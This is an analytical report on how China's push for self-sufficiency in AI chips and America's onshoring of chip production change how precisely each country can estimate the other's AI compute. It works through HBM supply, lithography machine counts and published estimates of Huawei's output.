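# How Chinese chip self-sufficiency and American onshoring would change what each country can see of the other's AI compute

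## How AI chips are made and what it means to see a rival's compute

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. The American company Nvidia sells the most of these chips, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. Neither the United States nor China publishes a full count of the AI chips it makes or holds, so each has to estimate the other's total from company accounts, trade records, factory equipment and the chips themselves.

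The accuracy of such an estimate depends heavily on where the chips come from. A chip whose parts cross several borders leaves records with several foreign companies and customs offices. If one country makes every part, most of those records stay in that country. What outsiders can count is changing because China is trying to build its entire AI chip supply at home and American firms are moving some of theirs from East Asia to the United States.

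### From lithography machine to data centre

An AI chip starts as a blank silicon wafer. A lithography machine projects patterns of light onto it, one layer at a time, and other tools turn those patterns into circuits. The densest circuits need extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines commercially. Chinese factories have none in production. They rely on immersion deep-ultraviolet machines (immersion DUV), which shine light of a longer wavelength through water, and export controls limit their access even to these, according to CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026). To print fine features with DUV, a factory has to pattern the same layer several times, which slows output and raises cost. The resulting circuits are still coarser; Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the best process in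 mass production at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has about half the transistor density of the one Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

The factory then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. The share of dies that work, called the yield, falls steeply as dies get larger, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's worked example, a process that yields 70% for small phone dies of 137 mm² would yield only 12% for dies of 800 mm², which is close to the largest size a factory can print. So an outsider who knew a factory's wafer starts per month, the usual measure of its capacity, could still badly misjudge how many working chips it makes.

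Memory comes from a separate production line. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies, and leading AI chips need it because a fast logic die would otherwise sit idle waiting for data. Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks, usually on a densely wired slab of silicon. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for instance, combines two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks. A failure at this stage wastes all the working dies in the package.

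Finished chips go into servers and racks. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 weaker ones across 16 racks. The racks then go into data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Nvidia names its main suppliers in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), which it files with the American securities regulator. The names of Huawei's suppliers below come mostly from outside analysts.

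| Step | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, including EUV | ASML immersion DUV at SMIC |
| Logic wafers | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC; earlier also TSMC |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Samsung and SK Hynix stacks from stockpiles or smuggling; CXMT and XMC (China) starting up |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC's CoWoS process | Undisclosed; JCET, Tongfu and Huatian are established Chinese packaging firms |
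| Server assembly | Hon Hai, Wistron, Fabrinet | Assemblers undisclosed; Huawei designs the systems |

The right-hand column is less certain than it looks. When Huawei announced its Ascend 950 chips, it advertised memory of its own design but did not disclose how it made that memory, what packaging it used or which factory produced the chip (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*). For the previous model, the 910C, Tom's Hardware could not establish whether SMIC packaged the chip or passed the work to a firm such as JCET (*China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*). The origin of Huawei's memory is still unclear. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) describes Huawei as shipping HBM from an unnamed source at a time when no Chinese maker has it in volume.

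### Ceilings, estimates and declarations

Visibility here means how precisely an outsider can estimate a country's AI chip production or stock, expressed as a percentage error in either direction. For example, suppose a country makes 1 million AI chips in a year and its rival does not know the total.

The rival might learn from foreign memory sellers that the country obtained enough HBM for 1.4 million chips. This sets a ceiling on production, so the estimate ranges from zero to 1.4 million, or 700,000 plus or minus 100%. If the rival can also see at least 600,000 of the new chips in use in data centres, it has a floor as well, and the range narrows to 1 million plus or minus 40%.

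A point estimate gives the most likely number. Analysts might combine the memory purchases with the factory's equipment and a guess at its yield, and arrive at 1 million, give or take 30%. The accuracy of that figure depends on the guess about yield. Analysts don't need that guess to set a ceiling, because they can assume that every part works.

The country might also declare a figure, such as 980,000. A declaration has no error range and may be false, but if inspectors can check it to within 5%, it becomes the best of these numbers. Without inspectors, the ceiling is useful again because it limits how much the country could be hiding. If the country declares 800,000 chips and could not have made more than 1.4 million, it can be hiding 600,000 at most. If the ceiling is below the amount a treaty allows, others can confirm compliance without knowing the exact figure.

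### Production, stock and computing power

Production is what a country makes in a year. Stock is all the AI chips it holds and can still use. The two are linked by simple bookkeeping:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + production + imports − exports − chips retired

China imports a large number of AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with export controls, before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. For the United States, exports matter more, because American chip firms sell worldwide and their output therefore differs from the American stock of chips.

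Because production has grown so fast, most of the total comes from recent years. If a country makes 1 million chips one year, 2 million the next and 4 million the year after, 6 million of its 7 million chips are less than two years old. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data reports that the designers it covers sold over 10 million H100-equivalents (a unit of computing power) in 2025, about half of everything they had sold up to then. It also gives a chip's typical working life as three to six years. While growth continues at anything like this rate, an observer who loses track of production for two years no longer knows what most of the stock consists of.

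An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides that chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work, by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second, or 0.51 H100-equivalents, so two of them roughly equal one H100.

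Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents makes Nvidia's lead over Huawei much larger. By Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026, Nvidia will produce about four times as many chips as Huawei (5.9 million against 1.5 million) but about 26 times as much computing power (23 million H100-equivalents against 880,000). Even a perfect chip count would leave some uncertainty about computing power, because the conversion depends on the chip model. Huawei's older 910C does not support the 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit arithmetic, which puts it at about 0.8 of an H100. An outsider who knew that Huawei had made exactly 1.5 million chips, but not which ones, could only place the total between 760,000 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

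H100-equivalents also have a known bias, because they measure arithmetic and ignore memory. By ChinaTalk's figures, the 1.5 million H20s come to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, but the H20 has high memory bandwidth and is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models for users. H100-equivalents are still the most convenient common scale, but they understate the capacity of a country with many memory-heavy chips to run finished models.

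### Why governments would want mutual counts

Governments that fear the effects of rapid AI progress might agree to limit or cut compute, but they could not verify either without knowing the total. Suppose two countries agree to halve their stocks, and one reports 1 million chips and destroys 500,000 in front of inspectors. If it really had 1.4 million, it keeps 900,000 and has cut its stock by only 36%. The inspectors could count every destroyed chip correctly and still miss this, because the starting figure was wrong. An agreement would therefore probably begin with a baseline declaration, a list of existing chips and factories that later counts can be checked against. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives its parties 120 days to find and inventory their chips.

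Rules about how countries use their chips run into the same problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a ban on training runs above a certain size. Their method is to locate the chips, then verify how they have been used, until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. This fails if chips are missing from the inventory. They prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites, and partly because the supply chain is narrow and well suited to monitoring. A fully Chinese supply chain might be just as narrow, with a handful of factories at each step, but it would be harder to monitor because every firm in it would answer to the government under inspection.

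### An unequal starting point

American chip firms publish much more than Huawei does. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, including $89.0 billion from data centre products in the three months to 26 July 2026 (*Quarterly Results*, 2026). Anyone, including analysts in Beijing, can divide such figures by an average price to estimate the number of chips sold. Nvidia occasionally discloses information that can be used to check these estimates. Epoch AI's revenue model estimated that 2.54 million Blackwell chips had shipped by October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million implied by a statement from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

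Chip numbers are harder to estimate for other American firms. Google does not disclose how many of its own AI chips it buys, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the accounts of Broadcom, the listed company that supplies them. Epoch AI's first published estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was 2.5 million chips, but Amazon then announced a figure of 1.4 million.

Huawei has no listed shares and publishes no comparable figures for its AI chips, so Epoch AI combines outside analysts' counts. For 2025, these range from 200,000, a US Commerce Department figure that may cover only chips with no foreign parts, to about 800,000. Epoch AI's own range for that year is 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, about 16% either side of the midpoint. That stated margin is about as good as its record on Nvidia, but nobody has been able to check the Huawei estimate against a company figure. The Trainium2 episode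 shows how far off a careful estimate can be before such a check.

Huawei does publish product roadmaps. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, reports that the company has brought its next processor forward to early 2027 and plans yearly upgrades through 2029. Roadmaps help outsiders convert chip counts into computing power, but they are little help in estimating the counts themselves. Not all Chinese firms keep their output secret. Cambricon, a smaller designer listed in Shanghai, reported making 127,673 units in 2025.

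The visibility gap is the difference between how precisely each country can estimate the other's output. If China could estimate American output to within 10% and the United States could estimate Chinese output to within 30%, the gap would be 20 percentage points in China's favour. But percentages make the country watching the larger producer look better informed than it is, because the same percentage error covers more output. On the 2026 estimates, a 4% error about Nvidia's output is as large as Huawei's entire output.

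Two changes in where chips come from would affect these numbers. The first is China's pursuit of self-sufficiency, which means making AI chips without imported tools, memory, dies or packaging. China has made more progress with some inputs than with others. Of Huawei's estimated 1.5 million chips in 2026, Epoch AI thinks only 240,000 contain Chinese HBM, while half use a simpler memory that Chinese firms can already supply. Each time Huawei replaces an imported part, the United States loses a foreign seller whose deliveries it can count. The second change is American onshoring, which means moving chip fabrication, memory production and packaging into the United States. Nvidia's supply chain is still mainly in Asia, but the company says in its *2026 Annual Report* that it is expanding into the United States and Latin America. As that happens, China would lose some of the Taiwanese and South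 Korean trade records that now help it follow American output, although it could still read Nvidia's quarterly accounts.

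## How foreign inputs reveal Chinese chip output today

Huawei needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging capacity to finish an AI chip, so a shortage of any one limits how many it can make. An outsider can therefore set an upper limit on Huawei's output by counting just one of these inputs, and the limit is tightest when that input is the scarcest. In 2025 the scarcest was HBM, and South Korean firms had made nearly all of it.

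### One scarce part is enough

A company's output of a given chip cannot exceed the smallest of these numbers:

- usable logic dies ÷ dies per chip
- usable memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip
- the number of chips its packaging lines can assemble

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip in 2025, uses two dies and eight memory stacks. Suppose Huawei has 3 million usable dies, 8 million stacks and enough packaging capacity for 2 million chips. The dies are enough for 1.5 million chips but the memory is enough for only 1 million, so Huawei can make at most 1 million. An outsider who counted only the stacks would get the same limit, while counting only the dies would give a looser but still valid ceiling of 1.5 million. The count has to include parts left over from earlier years, so the ceiling usually covers several years of combined output.

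*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counts 13 million foreign HBM stacks that China had obtained. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so that is enough memory for at most 1.6 million 910Cs. This ceiling doesn't depend on how many of SMIC's dies work or how many packages fail, because defects can only reduce output.

They also estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, which have half the logic and memory of a 910C. If two 910Bs count as one 910C, the best estimate for the two years is equivalent to about 1 million 910Cs, and the ceiling was roughly 60% higher.

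A count of logic dies would have been much less useful. Patel and colleagues thought Chinese output could pass 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory, but would be 250,000 to 300,000 with only the HBM they expected from CXMT, China's largest memory maker.

A ceiling on chip output based on memory supply can be too low if China makes its own HBM, smuggles in more than outsiders notice, or designs chips that don't need it. Chinese production hardly mattered in 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites a SemiAnalysis projection that CXMT would make 40,000 stacks that year, enough for 5,000 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling added much more, enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs.

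Chip redesign has done the most to weaken estimates based on foreign inputs. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could not make 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and judged slower kinds of memory unsuitable for leading models. Ten days later, Huawei published a roadmap that included the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses slower memory. Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make 750,000 chips with HBM in 2026, which is below the 1 million limit, and another 750,000 without it.

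### Who can count an imported part

The seller has the best count of HBM stacks. Samsung knows how many it sold, when and to whom, and Patel and colleagues attribute 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks to its direct sales to China. Order books aren't public, so analysts have to estimate unit sales by dividing the revenue in company accounts by price, as they do for Nvidia.

Estimates based on suppliers' revenue can be quite accurate. TSMC reports how much of its wafer revenue comes from each generation of its technology, and Epoch AI divides the figure for the 3-nanometre process by an assumed price of $20,000 a wafer. For the first quarter of 2025, revenue of $4.87 billion gives 244,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis's figure was 215,000, and over the four quarters of that year Epoch AI's figures were between 4% and 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. HBM is harder to estimate because its makers do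 not consistently report it separately from other memory. Total sales also do not show how much went to China, so the public count of China's HBM stacks is an analyst's reconstruction.

Customs authorities hold declarations that identify the shipper, but they generally publish only totals by product category and country, which combine HBM with other memory. HBM may also be shipped inside another product. Patel and colleagues report that CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors, got HBM into China by supplying it on chips that did not work. A customs officer who relied on the declaration would have thought the shipment contained processors.

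Export licences are more informative, since applicants must describe the product, the quantity and the buyer. Governments can also ask follow-up questions, and IFP has drafted some for the American export-control agency to ask applicants and chip suppliers. The applications are normally confidential, and they cover only trade that a company has asked permission for, so they reveal little about smuggled HBM.

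Anyone who can obtain a chip and pay a laboratory can commission a teardown. TechInsights, a Canadian firm, took apart several Huawei 910Cs and found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The original maker can sometimes date a part. Notebookcheck reports that TSMC said the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent product.

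A teardown shows analysts which companies' sales to count and how many dies and memory stacks each chip needs, but not how many chips exist. It also covers only a few chips, and finding foreign parts in those does not rule out a large batch with Chinese ones.

Governments therefore have an advantage. But the most useful sales records belong to companies in South Korea and Taiwan, and American officials depend on those companies and their governments to share them.

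### Rebuilding Huawei's 2026 output from its memory

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 chip output by splitting it according to where the memory comes from, matching each memory supply to the chip that can use it, and adding up the results. The chip numbers below are Epoch AI's. The H100-equivalents in each row are calculated from its conversion rates, about 0.8 for a 910C and 0.51 for either version of the 950.

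| Memory | Chip | Number | H100-equivalents | Basis of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Press report of Huawei's plan |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | Counted sales minus estimated use, plus distributors' revenue |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | Forecast of factory output |
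| Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Distributors' revenue |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | |

The 430,000 chips in the second row have the firmest basis. Epoch AI starts with the 13 million stacks and assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. It then subtracts the memory in the chips Huawei had already made, which it puts at 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of packages fail and that their memory is lost, so Huawei would have used 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million stacks, after the same losses, are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The other 150,000 come from smuggling in 2025, which let Huawei save enough of its stockpile to make that many more chips in 2026.

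Small changes in the assumptions change this estimate a lot, because the remainder is much smaller than the numbers it comes from. If Huawei got 90% of the stacks, the stockpile would yield 410,000 chips instead of 280,000. If it got 70%, it would yield 150,000. A ten-point change in the packaging success rate has the same effect. The imports firmly limit the total Huawei could build from the stockpile, but they are a much weaker guide to how much it had left at the start of a particular year.

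Estimates of smuggled HBM are weaker still. Epoch AI bases its estimate on the monthly revenue published by two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday. It treats revenue above their normal level as sales of restricted HBM, converts that revenue to gigabytes at $15 each, and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. It calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues had already written in September 2025 that they believed this route had closed, because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal. They allowed that other routes might exist. Sales through those routes would not appear in the two companies' accounts.

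Chinese HBM has no foreign seller whose sales can be checked. The estimate of 240,000 chips relies on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, a guess that Huawei gets 75% of the output, and an assumption that XMC, a smaller maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT. Assumptions about timing affect the result more than any of these. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its estimated capacity only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, which together cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

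The largest number, 750,000 950PRs, is Huawei's reported shipping plan, not an estimate based on memory supply. The memory evidence shows only that CXMT makes enough of the slower kind to support hundreds of thousands of these chips.

Of the 1.5 million chips, only the 280,000 from the stockpile are estimated from counted imports, and that estimate also depends on assumptions about Huawei's share and its losses. These chips make up 19% of the total and about a quarter of the computing power. Epoch AI notes that its total closely matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. The match is weaker support than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total already comes from another press report about Huawei's plans.

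### Why published estimates disagree

The estimates for 2025 come from people with different information, some of whom have a stake in the answer. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, gave Congress the lowest estimate, as Wccftech reported in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. McGuire, a former official who helped design those controls, defends them in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, which cites sources familiar with Huawei's plans. Bloomberg also relied on people who knew the plans, in an article that Gulf News republished as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

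The Japanese bank Mizuho gave its figure in a research note described in TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). The Wire China found the highest figure, Nvidia's, in a report that Nvidia gave the American government while seeking permission to sell advanced chips to China.

| Estimate | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | at most 200,000 | Ascend "production capacity" |
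| Bloomberg | about 300,000 | 910Cs only, from a total of up to 1 million dies |
| McGuire's sources | 300,000–400,000 | AI chips |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | Shipments of 910As, 910Bs and 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Ascend chips produced |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Ascend chips, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Nvidia | 1 million | AI chips sold |

Some of this spread disappears when the estimates are counted in the same unit. Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 dies, which leaves up to 400,000 for the 910B, a chip with one die. Huawei could then have made 700,000 chips in all, the same as Mizuho's figure. But Patel and colleagues' 805,000 chips contain about 1.46 million dies, 46% more than Bloomberg's 1 million.

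IFP reached a similar result by converting five estimates of Huawei's output into the computing power of Nvidia's B300, a chip worth about 3.8 H100s on IFP's scale. For 2025, SemiAnalysis's estimate came to 146,000 B300-equivalents, 54% more than Bloomberg's 95,000, and the lowest of the five was 40,000. For 2026, SemiAnalysis expected output to fall to 62,000 because Huawei would run out of memory, while Bloomberg's sources expected it to rise to 160,000.

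Confusing dies with chips can double an estimate. Bloomberg reported that Huawei was aiming for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, but CEO Insights Asia (2025) reported this as 1.6 million chips. Each 910C uses two dies, so that many dies would make only 800,000 910Cs. Huawei can also have more dies than it has memory for. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough logic dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, some of which would have to wait for HBM.

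Stockpiles make it unclear which chips count toward a year's output. Huawei can take a die that TSMC made in 2024, assemble it into a chip in 2025, and sell the chip in 2026. Bloomberg's totals include dies that Huawei already had in inventory. Kessler spoke of production capacity, which may leave out chips built around foreign dies. If it does, that would explain much of the difference between his figure and the others.

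Analysts also disagree about the size of the inventory. Sources quoted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, said Huawei had more than 2 million dies from TSMC, according to TrendForce. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million, which would cover every chip they think Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 if nearly all of the dies worked. IFP suggested that China might not yet have produced Ascend chips domestically in volume, because every known teardown had found foreign dies and memory. The output totals do not show whether SMIC contributed many of the dies or almost none.

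Yield is the biggest problem in estimating chip output from factory capacity. IFP cites estimates that between 5% and 20% of Ascend dies work, while Mizuho put the 910C's yield at around 30%. About 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer, and each chip uses two. If SMIC devoted 10,000 wafers a month to them, a 5% yield would give enough working dies for 240,000 chips a year, and a 30% yield enough for 1.44 million.

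Close agreement between estimates can also mislead, because the estimates often share sources. Nvidia's report contained no new modelling and drew on SemiAnalysis, Wall Street firms and think tanks. Epoch AI's work on 2026 uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts of CXMT's capacity. Epoch's estimate of 800,000 for 2025 and Patel and colleagues' 805,000 should not be treated as two independent counts.

Figures can also change when other writers cite them. McGuire says SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The firm's report, by Patel and colleagues, gives 805,000 for that year, and gives 250,000 to 300,000 as the number that Chinese memory could support in 2026. Three months after that report came out, McGuire also described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate.

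Estimates for 2024 still differ. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited reports of 200,000 910Bs. Patel and colleagues later put Huawei's total for that year at 507,000 chips, most of them 910Bs, and Nvidia's report gave a range of 200,000 to 450,000.

### How precise the estimates are now

IFP's common scale can be used to quantify current visibility. If true output for 2025 lies between Bloomberg's figure and SemiAnalysis's, the range is 120,000 B300-equivalents plus or minus 21%. With all five estimates, it is 93,000 plus or minus 57%. The narrower range assumes that two disputed estimates fall on either side of the true figure, while the wider one gives full weight to a low estimate that probably leaves out chips with foreign dies. A reasonable starting point, based on judgement rather than measurement, is that the public could know 2025 output to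 within about 40% either way.

American intelligence agencies may make better estimates, since they can combine licence files and allies' sales records with their own sources, but the public can't tell how much better. Kessler's figure is the only official one here, and it came without an error range or a clear statement of what it included.

Forecasts have been less accurate than estimates of past output. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 converts to about 230,000 B300-equivalents on IFP's scale, well above the forecasts from SemiAnalysis (62,000) and Bloomberg (160,000). Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's figure would be about 130,000, between the two forecasts. Much of the forecasts' apparent error therefore came from the 950PR, which got around the HBM shortage.

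The 40% range is also for a year when foreign firms made almost every HBM stack in Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI's numbers, about two-thirds of Huawei's chips in 2026, or 990,000, have memory that probably came from a Chinese firm. Foreign sellers' records can't set an upper limit on the number of those chips, so the range for 2026 is probably already wider than 40%.

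## Domestic lithography and the count of chipmaking machines

Despite Huawei's switch to Chinese memory, SMIC still prints Huawei's logic dies on immersion DUV machines from ASML. China had imported about 343 immersion machines by early 2026. An outsider can use that count to calculate how many wafers the machines could process in a year, which gives another upper limit on chip output, though a much looser one than the limit from memory. China has also begun building its own machines, which will not appear in any foreign company's sales.

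### From machines to wafers

Every layer of a chip needs at least one exposure in a lithography machine, or scanner, so each wafer passes through scanners dozens of times. The yearly limit is:

wafers = machines × wafers per hour × 8,760 hours × uptime ÷ exposures per wafer

Uptime is the share of the year in which a machine is running.

Most of the inputs are in AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank. The ASML models that China has bought most often can expose 275 to 330 wafers an hour. A chip of the 7 nm generation, the most advanced that China makes in quantity, needs more than 80 lithography steps. Without EUV, a factory has to expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times each. If those 12 layers take three exposures on average and the other 68 take one, a wafer needs 104 exposures, or about 100. With an assumed uptime of 80%, one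 machine can then handle:

275 × 8,760 × 0.8 ÷ 100 ≈ 19,000 wafers a year

A true ceiling requires more generous assumptions. Older, simpler scanners can print the coarse layers, so not every layer needs an immersion machine. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a comparison in which a 7 nm process without EUV needs about 19 multipatterning masks, counting up to the second layer of wiring. At 19 exposures per wafer, 330 wafers an hour and no downtime, the same machine could handle 152,000 wafers a year, eight times the first figure.

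Even the lower figure is far more than Huawei needs. Huawei reportedly aims to make 1.6 million dies in 2026. At about 80 dies per wafer, that would take 20,000 wafers if every die worked, which is roughly what one machine can expose in a year. If only one die in five worked, it would take about five machines.

### How many machines China has bought

The figure of 343 comes from a count by the Centre for Technology and Statecraft (CTS). *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) made the count public in October. According to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), the 343 are all the immersion machines delivered to China since 2012, and 270 of them are ASML's NXT:1980i. Patterns from different machines of this model line up to within 2.5 nm, which is precise enough for the repeated exposures that 7 nm chips need. Another 28 are newer models, the NXT:2000i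 and NXT:2050i.

The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives a much lower number, saying that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The number is lower mostly because it excludes machines from before 2021 and after 2024. CTS thinks Chinese firms bought 89 machines in 2025 alone.

The wording is also a little misleading, since "DUV" normally includes simpler machines that don't use water. ASML sold 374 DUV machines of all kinds in 2024, and China accounted for 41% of its system sales that year. At that share, China would have bought about 150 in 2024 alone, so 180 over four years almost certainly refers to immersion machines only. The two figures then fit together:

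| Period | Immersion machines | How the number arises |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2020, plus early 2026 | about 74 | What remains of the 343 |
| 2021–2023 | about 90 | 180 minus the purchases of 2024 |
| 2024 | about 90 | CTS |
| 2025 | about 89 | CTS |
| Total | 343 | CTS |

The split is approximate because CTS's figures for 2024 and 2025 cover only the NXT:1980i. Any other models bought in those years would reduce the numbers in the first two rows.

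AEI also estimates about 90 machines for 2024, but this is weak confirmation. AEI multiplied ASML's worldwide sales of 129 immersion machines by an estimated Chinese share of 70%, and CTS may have used a similar method. WinFuture notes that ASML's published figures are not detailed enough to check CTS's numbers for either year.

Governments could get a much more accurate count, because few inputs to Chinese chips have so few sellers or such complete records. ASML has 98.7% of the market for immersion machines, so it alone knows of nearly every sale. Its only competitor, Nikon, sold 11 worldwide in its 2024 financial year and none in the next three quarters. The Dutch government has required export licences for the NXT:2000i and newer models since 2023, and for the NXT:1980i since September 2024, so it should have its own record of recent sales.

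The number of machines delivered can differ from the number working. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in lithography, puts the number in operation at about 350, but WinFuture says it is unclear how many of the more capable machines are still running. Some may never have started. Gerke's *China hortet ASML-Technik* says China's hoard should be enough for several years of expansion, which suggests that factories are holding machines in reserve.

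### Machines that can change jobs

If the outsider estimates that there are 270 capable machines, each able to process 19,000 wafers a year, together they could process about 5 million 7 nm wafers annually. That would be enough for 200 million 910Cs if every die worked. This ceiling is more than 100 times Huawei's estimated output for 2026, whereas the ceiling based on foreign memory was about 60% above the best estimate.

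The main reason is that most of these machines make chips other than AI chips. Chinese factories use immersion scanners for memory and for the older logic chips that go into cars and appliances. CXMT alone may be starting 350,000 memory wafers a month by the end of 2026, and its best processes depend on immersion scanners. An outsider needs to know how many scanners work on AI chips to set a useful upper limit on AI chip output, and can't determine that from export records.

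Ball (2025) testified to Congress that the same immersion machines can make 28 nm chips, which export rules allow, and 7 nm chips, which the rules are meant to prevent. The Dutch government has let certain Chinese firms buy one of these machines, the NXT:1980i, to make older chips. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that American lawmakers worry companies will buy equipment for an older facility and later move it to an advanced one.

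If one die in five works, 14 reassigned scanners, or 5% of the 270, could expose enough wafers for about 2 million extra 910Cs a year. The total number of scanners in China would not change. The factory would also need enough etching and deposition tools to match, but Chinese firms already supply more than 40% of those, so foreign sales records are becoming a poor guide to how many of these tools China has, too.

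Machines can also improve after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes independent engineers upgrading ASML scanners in China with parts from secondary channels, which can raise both accuracy and speed. An estimate based on ASML's original specifications would not include these gains.

The machine count is a poor guide to how many AI chips Huawei made in a given year. It is more useful for estimating the most that China's whole chip industry could produce, and for detecting a rapid rise in that maximum. Even these uses depend on a complete count.

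### The machines from Shanghai

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. The next day Reuters, citing one anonymous source, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has about $1 billion in registered capital. It seems to have absorbed engineers from SMEE, China's oldest maker of lithography machines, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with ties to Huawei.

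Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts the planned "mass production" at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers around 130 immersion machines in a typical year. SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, will receive the first machines and test them on production lines, but will not yet rely on them for volume. The machine reportedly prints 28 nm features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm with several. Nobody has published its speed or accuracy. The *Financial Times* compared an earlier Yuliangsheng machine, which SMIC began testing in 2025, with an ASML model from 2008.

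If Aishengna meets both targets, China will have 25 machines that no foreign company sold. They would make up about 7% of a fleet of 368, and the other 343 would be imports. Further ASML deliveries would lower that share. The share of capacity would also be lower if the domestic machines were slow or unreliable. If imports stopped and Aishengna kept making 20 machines a year, its share of the fleet would reach 20% by the end of 2030.

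A 7% error in the machine count hardly matters to a ceiling that is already 100 times too high. The domestic machines matter more as a possible way to equip a factory that outsiders don't know about. At a quarter of the speed assumed above for ASML's machines, 25 domestic ones could process 119,000 wafers a year. If one die in five worked, that would be 1.9 million working dies, more than Huawei's whole target for 2026. There is no evidence yet that the domestic machines can do this. But even after accounting for all 343 imports, an inspector could no longer conclude that China had no other way to print advanced chips.

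Foreign suppliers may still be able to count the new machines indirectly. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan and that late deliveries have held production to five machines in 2026. In another article, the outlet says it is not known which Japanese parts, if any, the machines contain. If the first report is right, Japanese exporters could estimate how many machines Aishengna can build.

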